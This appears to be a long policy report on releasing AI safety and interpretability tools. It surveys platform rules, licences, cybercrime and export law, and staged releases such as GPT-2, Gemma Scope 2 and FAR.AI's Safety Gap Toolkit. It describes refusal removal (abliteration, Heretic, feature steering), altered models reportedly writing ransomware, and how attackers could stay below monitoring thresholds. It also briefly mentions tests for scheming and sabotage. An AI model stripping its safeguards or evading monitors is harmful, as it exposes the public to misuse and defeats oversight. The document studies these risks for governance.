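GitHub now forbids people to use the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", by which it means overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. The rule bans delivering malware from GitHub but allows posting exploits for research. GitHub may restrict a copy of dual-use code, usually by putting it behind a login, if attackers are abusing the code very widely and using GitHub to distribute it in an ongoing campaign. It keeps restrictions temporary where it can, and owners can appeal. GitHub's stated reason for the March removal would no longer be enough under this wording, because attackers can exploit a flaw without using GitHub.

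When the *Financial Times* asked about Heretic in May 2026, GitHub restated this rule. According to *The Irish Times*, the company said it prohibits content that directly supports attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. In the quoted reply, GitHub did not mention any review of Heretic.

The rule fits Heretic poorly because Heretic changes a model on the user's own computer and causes none of the listed technical harms. The rule still fits poorly if the user later asks the altered model how to make a weapon.

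Another GitHub rule forbids projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers a project's context, including its settings, marketing, documentation and the support its maintainers offer. The rule might therefore allow a general program for removing a model's refusals, but it would forbid the same code if it came with instructions for undressing people in photographs.

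GitHub's Acceptable Use Policies prohibit unlawfully sharing software that bypasses licence-key checks, which would cover a program for cracking Cobalt Strike. They have no equivalent rule for software that bypasses a model's safeguards. If GitHub added one, it would need to exempt research code such as the repository Arditi and colleagues published with their paper.

### Hugging Face and altered models

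Hugging Face hosts the models that people make with such tools. Its content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. A model without refusals will often write malicious code on request, but its maker may not have designed it for that. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, so it could remove altered models without changing the policy.

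Hugging Face has not applied the policy consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A version by someone else also stayed up, though its makers described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had generated working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

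A test based on advertised purpose is also easy to evade, because an uploader can rename a model without changing its weights. Testing what the model can do instead would catch many more models, including some that legitimate security testers use. Heretic's developer, Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research made the method possible, said he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thought offering the finished models to everyone was a different matter.

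According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, but doing so opens a public discussion. This would be a bad way to report a hidden backdoor, because attackers could read the report before a fix was ready.

Hugging Face has come under more official pressure over sexual imagery. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, which are applications that people run through the company's website. Among nearly 500 of them, 3% showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how it reviews Spaces before they go public and why it had reportedly claimed that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible.

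Hugging Face changed its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about models that Australians had used to create child sexual exploitation material. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate such material or pro-terror material, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. eSafety says this duty applies to all account holders, although ConductAtlas labels it as a rule for Australian users. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

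This duty could affect altered models more than the ban on malicious code does, because it depends on how others might misuse an upload, not only on what the uploader intended. A person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result without any other safeguard makes such misuse easier. However, the examples in eSafety's announcement concern sexual imagery, so they don't show whether the regulator would apply the duty to a general text model.

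### What a model licence can do

Some developers prohibit refusal removal in their model licences. Google's Gemma Prohibited Use Policy, part of the Gemma 3 terms, bans "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Anyone who distributes an altered version must pass the same restrictions on to its recipients. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3 similarly bans removing safety measures. *Financial Times* journalists therefore appear to have broken that policy when they tested Heretic on Llama 3.3.

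Google lists its ban among examples of "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" and has no specific exemption for safety research. A researcher who removes refusals to study them could argue that the work is none of these. But a cautious university lawyer might advise against relying on that argument, while someone planning a crime would probably ignore the licence.

Anyone who has the weights can edit them without Google's knowledge, because they are an ordinary file and the licence does not physically restrict what people do with it. To enforce the terms, Google has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and bring a claim, possibly in another country. It could also ask a website to remove an altered copy. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for infringement of intellectual property, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. Google did not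 mention its licence in its reply to the *Financial Times* about abliteration, as quoted.

Google dropped the restriction for Gemma 4, which it released in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify a work for any purpose. Weidmann therefore did not breach a ban like Gemma 3's when he removed Gemma 4's refusals. OpenAI also released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

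### Offences for making and supplying hacking tools

Criminal law has dealt with dual-use software for longer than model licences have. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw programs designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime, but only where there is criminal intent. Its drafters chose "primarily" because they thought prosecutors would find it too hard to prove that a program was designed exclusively for crime, and because covering every program that a criminal could use would have caught ordinary security software.

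Britain and Germany wrote their own versions:

| Law | Conduct it covers | What prosecutors must show about purpose or intent | Protection for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a tool | The tool is primarily for computer crime, and the person intends such use | Excludes work without a criminal purpose, such as authorised testing |
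| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining an article | Intent that someone use it for computer crime or, for suppliers, belief that this is likely | No specific exemption |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program | The program's purpose is illegal access to or interception of data, and the person is preparing such an offence | No specific exemption in the text |

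The British offence of supplying an article while believing that someone is likely to misuse it worried security researchers most. The developer of a popular testing tool may want defenders to use it while knowing that some criminals will too. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service partly addresses this by telling prosecutors in England and Wales to consider whether the developer wrote the program solely for crime, whether legitimate businesses sell it, and how widely people use it for lawful purposes. This lowers the risk for established tools, but a new research tool has no record of lawful use.

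British prosecutors have used the offence against people whose purpose was much clearer. Adam Mudd wrote and sold Titanium Stresser, a service that flooded websites with traffic to knock them offline. Customers used it to carry out more than 1.7 million attacks. Mudd pleaded guilty to charges that included making or supplying an article for computer crime, and a court sentenced him in 2017.

Germany introduced section 202c in 2007. A security company's manager, a university lecturer and a computer user challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court, fearing that it would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because they did not face a real risk of prosecution. Its reasoning supplied much of the protection that the law's wording lacked. A program's suitability for crime was not enough. Its author must have developed or modified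 it for a criminal purpose, and there must be outward evidence of that purpose, for example in the program's design or marketing.

These laws would rarely apply to someone who publishes a probe or a sparse autoencoder, because such tools have an obvious lawful purpose. Refusal removal is a harder case, mainly because the offences concern attacks on computers. The crimes Article 6 covers are illegal access, interception, and interference with data or systems. A person who removes refusals from a model on their own computer commits none of these, and bomb instructions are not a computer crime just because a model wrote them. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who sold an altered model specifically for writing ransomware, particularly under the British provision on belief.

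### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls connected to "intrusion software", largely because companies had been selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to extract or change data, or to make the device run instructions supplied from outside.

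The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled the export of systems that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and of technology for developing such software, but not of the intrusion software itself. They wanted to cover sellers of surveillance systems without treating every infected computer that crossed a border as an illegal export. But security researchers also develop exploits and send technical details to colleagues abroad, so the controls could apply to them too.

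In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally refuse one for products with certain capabilities, including exploits for flaws unknown to the vendor. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Other companies pointed out that an engineer might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office. Waiting for a licence would be particularly damaging during an attack, when defenders may have only hours to respond.

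The proposal did not restrict published software, because both Wassenaar and US export rules exempt it. A researcher could therefore post a tool publicly without a licence but might need one to share it privately with a trusted expert abroad, which created an incentive to publish. A similar rule for interpretability tools would penalise the cautious first step of a staged release but not the final, public one.

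The Commerce Department withdrew its plan, and the US asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exemptions apply only if the information goes to people responsible for fixing the flaw or handling the incident, or for coordinating that work, and is shared for that purpose. The members also narrowed the software controls to tools that command and control intrusion software, and exempted programs that do nothing but install updates with the owner's permission.

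The US finally introduced its controls on cybersecurity exports in 2022, with a licence exception that covers most ordinary transactions but excludes some countries and government customers. Exporters also can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation.

Refusal-removal software usually falls outside the definition of intrusion software. The definition describes device protections such as sandboxes, which keep code from running unsafely, and a model's trained refusals are not protections of this kind. The exemption for published software would also cover a freely available program such as Heretic. Governments could write a separate control for altered models, but they would then have to choose between exempting public releases and requiring researchers to get permission before they publish, the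 same choice that caused trouble in 2015.

### Access for evaluators under the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators access to models. Developers sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

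Signatories agree to give their evaluation teams adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and other raw outputs where appropriate. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer has considerable discretion over what access is appropriate and can take the security of the weights into account, so an evaluator has no automatic right to run an interpretability tool on a closed model.

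After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards gives evaluators much of what they would get by removing refusals from an open-weight model, without putting an altered copy into circulation. The developer can provide this access through an API or on its own hardware.

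The code also contains a form of safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, much less than Project Zero's 90 days. The developer can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The promise covers only evaluators who receive access under the code.

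### The US copyright exemption

American researchers asked for another kind of legal protection. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already protects good-faith security research. The work must be done solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in conditions designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to improve security or safety.

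In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers sought a similar exemption for studying bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI. The US Justice Department supported protection for this research. The Copyright Office recognised the research's value but advised against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Office believed the problems researchers described came mainly from providers' terms of service and account bans, not from section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account.

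The refusal therefore did not make AI safety research illegal, but it left researchers to rely on contracts and developers' promises. Even a successful petition would have done little for publishers of tools, because the Librarian can exempt the act of circumvention but not the distribution of tools for it. Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools that are primarily for circumvention. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

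### Proposals on refusal removal in 2026

Existing AI laws mostly regulate the companies that develop powerful models, not the people who alter them. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing refusals with Heretic takes only a tiny fraction of that, so a threshold based on computation will almost never apply to refusal removal, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

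The demonstrations of 2026 prompted concern in Congress. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, warned after the April briefing that the tools' easy availability made them more likely to reach the wrong person. The committee's account did not mention a bill to restrict them. The law firm Akerman expected policymakers in the US, the EU and the UK to reconsider whether open-weight AI should face distribution controls as a dual-use technology, but it did not name a specific proposal either. In the meantime, it advised companies to control who can modify the models they run.

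## How developers have staged, gated or withheld tools

Laws and platform rules leave most release decisions to developers. The table lists ten of these decisions by date. It includes GPT-2 and Inkling, which are language models rather than tools, because their developers have explained their reasoning more fully than most tool publishers.

| Release | What people received | What stayed private | Stated reason | What followed |
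|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | Four sizes of the model over nine months | Each larger size until its turn | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Others replicated it; OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic, May 2024 | A chatbot with one feature amplified | The weights and control of the feature | Research demonstration | Anthropic closed it after 24 hours |
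| National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | Remote access to the internals of open-weight models | Nothing secret, since the weights are public | The cost of running large models | – |
| Ember, Goodfire, December 2024 | A hosted steering service | Features linked to harmful content | Preventing misuse | An innocuous feature still produced a scam email |
| Circuit-tracing library, Anthropic, May 2025 | Code and a hosted interface | – | Wider study of how models work | Google DeepMind published compatible parts for newer models |
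| Safety Gap Toolkit, FAR.AI, July 2025 | Code that removes safeguards and tests the result | Answers to 1,111 hazardous questions | Measuring what safeguards hold back | Few developers reported such tests by March 2026 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind, December 2025 | SAEs and related tools for every size of Gemma 3 | – | Safety research | – |
| Inkling, Thinking Machines, 2026 | The weights of two models | – | Little added risk | – |
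| Models from a study of refusal removal, November 2026 | Most of the altered models, with code and settings | Five altered versions of Gemma-2-27B | – | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Internal access for Goodfire's researchers | Access for everyone else | Safer training | The pilot has only begun |

### GPT-2's four steps

GPT-2 could turn a short opening into several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish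 such work.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that four research institutions studied the larger versions before their public release, under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface that generated text for them, or both. These arrangements took extensive negotiation. In May, OpenAI also published a large collection of text generated by all four versions, so that other people could work on detecting such text before they could run the larger models.

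OpenAI used the research in its release decisions. Before the August release, Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might, so unselected articles would have scored lower. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had also compared different sizes of the model. People rated the credibility of the text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small final increase, 0.19, as a reason to release the full model.

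That argument uses OpenAI's own August release as the baseline for marginal risk. Measured against the May version, the increase would have been 0.84. Staging can therefore make each step look small even when the total increase is not. Tse and colleagues raise the same problem about successive releases by different developers.

Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a deployed detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts a website received, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both machine and human posts would catch 95 of the 100, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about 10. OpenAI still released its detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that the release would also help people evade detection.

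OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but most lacked the skill to carry it out, and OpenAI attributed their interest to the publicity around the February announcement. The discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues caution that this monitoring could not detect what skilled criminals or governments were doing. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because GPT-2 may not have been reliable enough to be worth misusing.

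The delay offered less protection over time. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it accepted that it could no longer rely on secrecy after describing the model and releasing smaller versions. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the planned releases partly to give the field a full example of a staged release.

GPT-2 was suited to staged release because its smaller versions were weaker, and how much harm each one caused helped indicate the risk of releasing the next. A publisher of sparse autoencoders could likewise release those for a small model first. A refusal direction is much harder to stage because it has no weaker version to release first.

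### Stages for open-weight models in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026 and published its release policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on 31 July. The company believes the safety of a release depends on both the model and the people who would have to cope with its misuse. It tests what harmful tasks the model can do, including after someone removes its guardrails. It also considers whether organisations can repair their systems or catch attacks in time.

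Defenders learn to cope with capable models by using them, but wider access also gives more attackers access. The company therefore proposes intermediate stages, such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each point it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might later release a model it had held back if defences improved. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because lessons from one model become less useful as AI advances.

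Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and general misuse, and fine-tuned the model to find out how much harm it could do at worst. Four outside organisations also tested it before release. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety group, covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not treat this comparison as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

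The fine-tuning test is unusual. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Inkling is another, although its developer does not count it among the most capable models.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment because developers can monitor a model and strengthen its safeguards before they give up control of the weights. A developer preparing to publish the weights can first offer hosted fine-tuning to see what people will do once they have their own copies. For that reason, the developer would normally not restrict what customers train the model on. If a customer trained a harmful version, it would still be on the developer's machines, and the developer could delete it.

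They also discuss three technical ways to give partial access, none of which is ready for general use:

- Split deployment puts some layers on the user's machine and keeps the rest on the developer's. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and nobody knows how much a developer must hide to prevent this in a large model. The two machines also have to communicate repeatedly while the model writes, which slows it down.
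- Hardware locking lets a model run only on approved, secure processors. These are too specialised for many developers and users.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Existing systems can practically handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

Split deployment would also let outsiders use some interpretability tools, because a user can read the activations in the layers that run on their own machine. The user could also steer those activations before sending them to the developer, so the developer would still have to check the model's answers.

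### Two open releases of interpretability tools

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published interpretability tools without any visible staging. Anthropic announced its circuit-tracing library on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, whose website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for people who don't want to run the code. The library produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Anthropic's examples use two small ones, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The library can also be used to steer a model, because users can change the value of a feature and see how the answer changes.

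Anthropic published the tools so that more people could help understanding of AI catch up with its capabilities, which are far ahead. The announcement does not discuss misuse or offer outsiders any way to examine Claude, whose weights are private. The library therefore exposes models from Google and Meta to more study than Anthropic's own, although those companies had already made such study possible by releasing the weights.

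Google DeepMind's release on 19 December 2025 was much larger. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer. Transcoders are readable stand-ins for parts of a model, of the kind that attribution graphs depend on. Making the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat that work, so withholding the collection would have hindered auditors.

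Google DeepMind wants researchers to use the tools to audit AI agents and develop defences against jailbreaks, false statements and flattery. It cites earlier work that used the first Gemma Scope to find information hidden in a model and to train safer models. Some of the new tools are for the chat versions of Gemma 3, and Google DeepMind suggests using them to study refusals. The announcement also shows a chatbot talking like a pirate after someone activates a set of pirate features. Like Anthropic's announcement, it does not discuss whether people could misuse the tools, even though the pirate example shows that the tools can change a model's behaviour.

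The experiments on attacks suggest that both decisions were reasonable. Random vectors weakened refusal about as much as SAE features did, and attackers could already remove refusal from these models in simpler ways. But neither announcement includes that argument or a test of it. A few sentences comparing the new tool with existing attacks would let outsiders check the decision and warn users that steering with a harmless-looking feature can weaken a model's safeguards.

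### Publishing a tool that removes safeguards

FAR.AI's toolkit is a harder case because it deliberately removes a model's safeguards. It does this with published methods, then compares the model before and after. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) observe that developers of open-weight models usually test only the version with its safety training intact. They found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured what their models could do once that training was removed.

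The comparison relies on a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, but correct answers indicate dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model agrees to answer. The safety gap is the increase in the product of accuracy and compliance after the safeguards are removed.

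In an invented example, a small model that is 50% accurate and complies with 4% of harmful requests scores 0.02. If it complies with 90% after the change, it scores 0.45, a gap of 0.43. A larger model with 80% accuracy and the same compliance rates goes from about 0.03 to 0.72, a gap of 0.69. The two models' refusals are equally fragile, but the larger model's gap is wider because it has more dangerous knowledge.

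Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and the gap widened as the models grew. Safety tests on intact models are therefore a worse guide to the risk of release for more capable models.

The product is only a rough estimate. A fully compliant model that knows nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing among four answers. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model answers harmful requests as accurately as harmless questions. A benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers would be a more direct test, but Dombrowski and colleagues know of none and warn that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

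Arditi and colleagues had defended publishing their method on the grounds that it changed little. Dombrowski and colleagues add that releasing their toolkit has a benefit, because people must remove a safeguard to learn what it holds back. They hope developers will use the toolkit to find hidden risks and test stronger safeguards. FAR.AI could have achieved this by giving developers the code privately. But public code also lets outsiders measure a company's model without its permission, and Dombrowski and colleagues explicitly want to make developers more accountable.

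The developers divided the material by how hazardous it was. For the compliance test, they published 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but not the answers. The division is less clear in the toolkit, which includes a small training set of harmful requests with compliant answers. This set deserved more caution than the code because it saves attackers the work of collecting such answers, although attackers no longer needed them to remove refusals.

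Casper and colleagues cite the toolkit as one of two recent frameworks for testing models against tampering, but say that neither covers the full range of ways to tamper with a model. They also say that most developers of leading open-weight models still report no such tests.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a study of removing refusals from models, Young (2026) released the altered models that a fixed rule had selected, along with the code, settings and logs, but withheld five versions of Gemma-2-27B. The licence is one possible reason. If Gemma 2 came with restrictions like Gemma 3's, sharing altered copies of it would carry more legal risk than sharing those of Gemma 4, which has no such restrictions.

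Withholding the five files prevents little, because the original Gemma-2-27B is public and anyone with suitable hardware can apply the published method to it. It slightly inconveniences people who only want to download a finished model. If Young had instead released the logs and test results without any altered models, other researchers could still have rebuilt the models to check the work, with some extra effort, and fewer ready-made models that don't refuse requests would be public.

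### Hosted access and vetted researchers

Hosting a tool keeps it under the provider's control, but providers have used hosting for different purposes. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) uses it to save money. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) report in *NNsight and NDIF* a growing gap in research on the internals of large models, which many groups cannot afford to run. Their free software, NNsight, lets a researcher write an experiment on an ordinary computer. NNsight records the experiment as a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a model that many users share.

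NDIF's models have open weights, so its access controls don't keep a determined attacker away from them. The same design could give a closed model more protection, because its developer could run outside researchers' experiments on its own machines and return only the results. The developer would have to reject requests that copied out the weights and check the answers of any model that a researcher steered. Auditors could then test an explanation by changing activations, and could leak only their results.

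Anthropic briefly let the public use a closed model it had steered. In May 2024 it found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and put a version online with that feature amplified. People reached it by clicking a bridge icon in the ordinary Claude interface, according to Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*, and it worked the bridge into almost any answer. Anthropic's own page, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, describes it as a research demo that was online for 24 hours.

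The demonstration was easy to reverse because users could only chat with the model. They could not change the feature's strength, choose another feature or download anything. The demonstration showed a wide audience what steering does, but nobody could have used it to audit Claude.

Goodfire gave users more control with Ember, its hosted steering service. In a December 2024 safety statement, Goodfire said it had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that it filtered users' messages and the model's answers. Safety researchers could apply to study the removed features. Korznikov and colleagues later obtained a scam email from Goodfire's public service despite the removals and filters.

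On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after the safety statement, Goodfire announced open SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. People who downloaded the SAEs could steer those models without going through Goodfire's input and output filters. In return for wider research use, Goodfire had given up most of the control that hosting provides for these two models.

In November 2026, under the agreement mentioned earlier, Goodfire's interpretability researchers began working inside OpenAI, where they use Goodfire's platform to monitor training and investigate unexpected behaviour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on both companies' announcements, the researchers can see internal signals from models in training and focus on "model forensics", which means using a model's internal calculations to find problems that ordinary monitoring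 misses.

This gives Goodfire access that no public release of a tool could provide. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz, though Goodfire will publish some findings as the work proceeds. Apollo Research, one of the other three assessors, has clearer publication terms. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

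In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and critics object that the pilots give them less. Mowshowitz points out that the pilots are short, that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that no pilot checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots as a first step, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

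Goodfire also has commercial reasons to keep OpenAI's goodwill. IT之家 cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several developers. That plan gives it reason to protect its reputation for sound work, but also to avoid embarrassing a large customer. Public access to the findings would help others judge how it handles this conflict.

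Vetting people has an advantage over vetting buyers of a program, because a buyer's copy can leak. Criminals could duplicate Cobalt Strike once a copy had leaked from an approved customer, whereas Goodfire's researchers work where the model already is. Hosting a tool without vetting its users loses much of this advantage. Abliteration.ai, for example, had no robust identity checks at its launch.

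### A release plan for three items

Suppose a team has trained SAEs on another company's open-weight chat model, written a steering library, and listed 60 features that seem related to safety. Some respond to harmful requests, and companies that host the model could monitor others for signs of fraud or hacking. One responds to an odd phrase that makes the model write insecure code. The team wants to publish as much as it safely can. All the figures below are invented.

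It begins by finding out what the tools would add to existing attacks. On 200 harmful requests that it has used for nothing else, it counts how many the model answers:

| Change to the model | Requests answered out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Steering with random vectors | 20 |
| Steering with the most damaging listed feature | 24 |
| Steering with the best combination of listed features | 80 |
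| Removing the refusal direction by a published method | 170 |

An attacker would choose the last method with or without the team's tools. In the earlier formula for added harm, n × (p − q) × h, both p and q are 85%, so the result is zero. This justifies an open release, provided the tools don't attract people who wouldn't otherwise attack the model.

The answer would change if the model had a defence that limited every existing method to 20 successful requests. The team's features would then raise attackers' success rate from 10% to 40%. With 100 attackers and one unit of harm per success, the tools would add 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 30 units of harm, and the team should keep the SAEs private or offer a hosted version that only reads activations. It would also need to repeat the test whenever it trained SAEs for a new model.

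The order of release matters because the three items are not independent. Once the SAEs are public, other people can run them on safe and harmful texts and rebuild much of the list from the features that activate differently. They can also steer with any feature by adding its decoder vector to the model's activations, which takes only a few lines of code. Publishing the SAEs therefore effectively releases most of the other two items, so the team has to finish any work that needs secrecy before publishing them.

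| Step | What the team shares | With whom | What it checks before going on | Can it undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First week | Evidence of the insecure-code flaw | The model's developer, then hosting companies | The developer can reproduce the flaw, and hosts have a tested filter | No, but few people know |
| 2. Second month | The SAEs and the full list | Three outside research groups, under an agreement | They confirm what the features do and repeat the attack test | Only in part, since someone could keep or leak a copy |
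| 3. Third month | A hosted steering demonstration | The public | Which ordinary settings weaken refusal | Yes, by switching it off |
| 4. Day 90 | Signed SAE files, with code for reading features | Everyone | Users can verify the files and repeat the published results | No |
| 5. Two weeks later | The steering library and an edited list | Everyone | – | No |

The team would disclose the flaw first, on the 90-day schedule from the earlier example. It would delay the upload only to wait for a specific fix that was nearly ready.

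The outside groups need the full list because its labels may be wrong. A feature that responds to news reports about fraud could easily be mistaken for one that detects fraud. The team asks each group to check features on new texts and to test whether changing those features affects the model's behaviour. If any group gets more than 170 harmful answers with the SAEs, the premise of the open release has failed, and the team stops before the public demonstration.

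In the hosted demonstration, users can adjust only features that have passed the refusal test, within fixed limits on strength. The team keeps the insecure-code feature out of the demonstration and checks the model's answers as well as users' requests. Suppose the model answers 11 harmful requests in the 200-request test when a feature for formal writing is set to strength 4, and 35 when it is set to 8. The team would set the library's default limit at 4, explain why, and include the test so that users can check their own vectors. Users can remove the limit once they have the code, but those who only want formal prose won't weaken the model's refusals by accident.

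The published library leaves out any function that automatically removes refusal behavior from a model's weights, since researchers who want to steer the model's tone don't need one.

The feature list needs more editing than the code. The team publishes the features that respond to harmful requests, with the evidence for each, because this saves auditors time and gives attackers no advantage on this model. It does not publish which features a given host monitors or the threshold that triggers an alarm, since this would help people write requests that stay below it. Hosts should still assume that attackers will work out some of the monitored features from the public SAEs.

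After the team uploads the SAEs on day 90, it can correct labels, replace a faulty file and warn users about a feature, but it cannot take back the copies that people have downloaded. One person who did not build the tools should therefore review the results of the first three steps and have the authority to postpone the upload.
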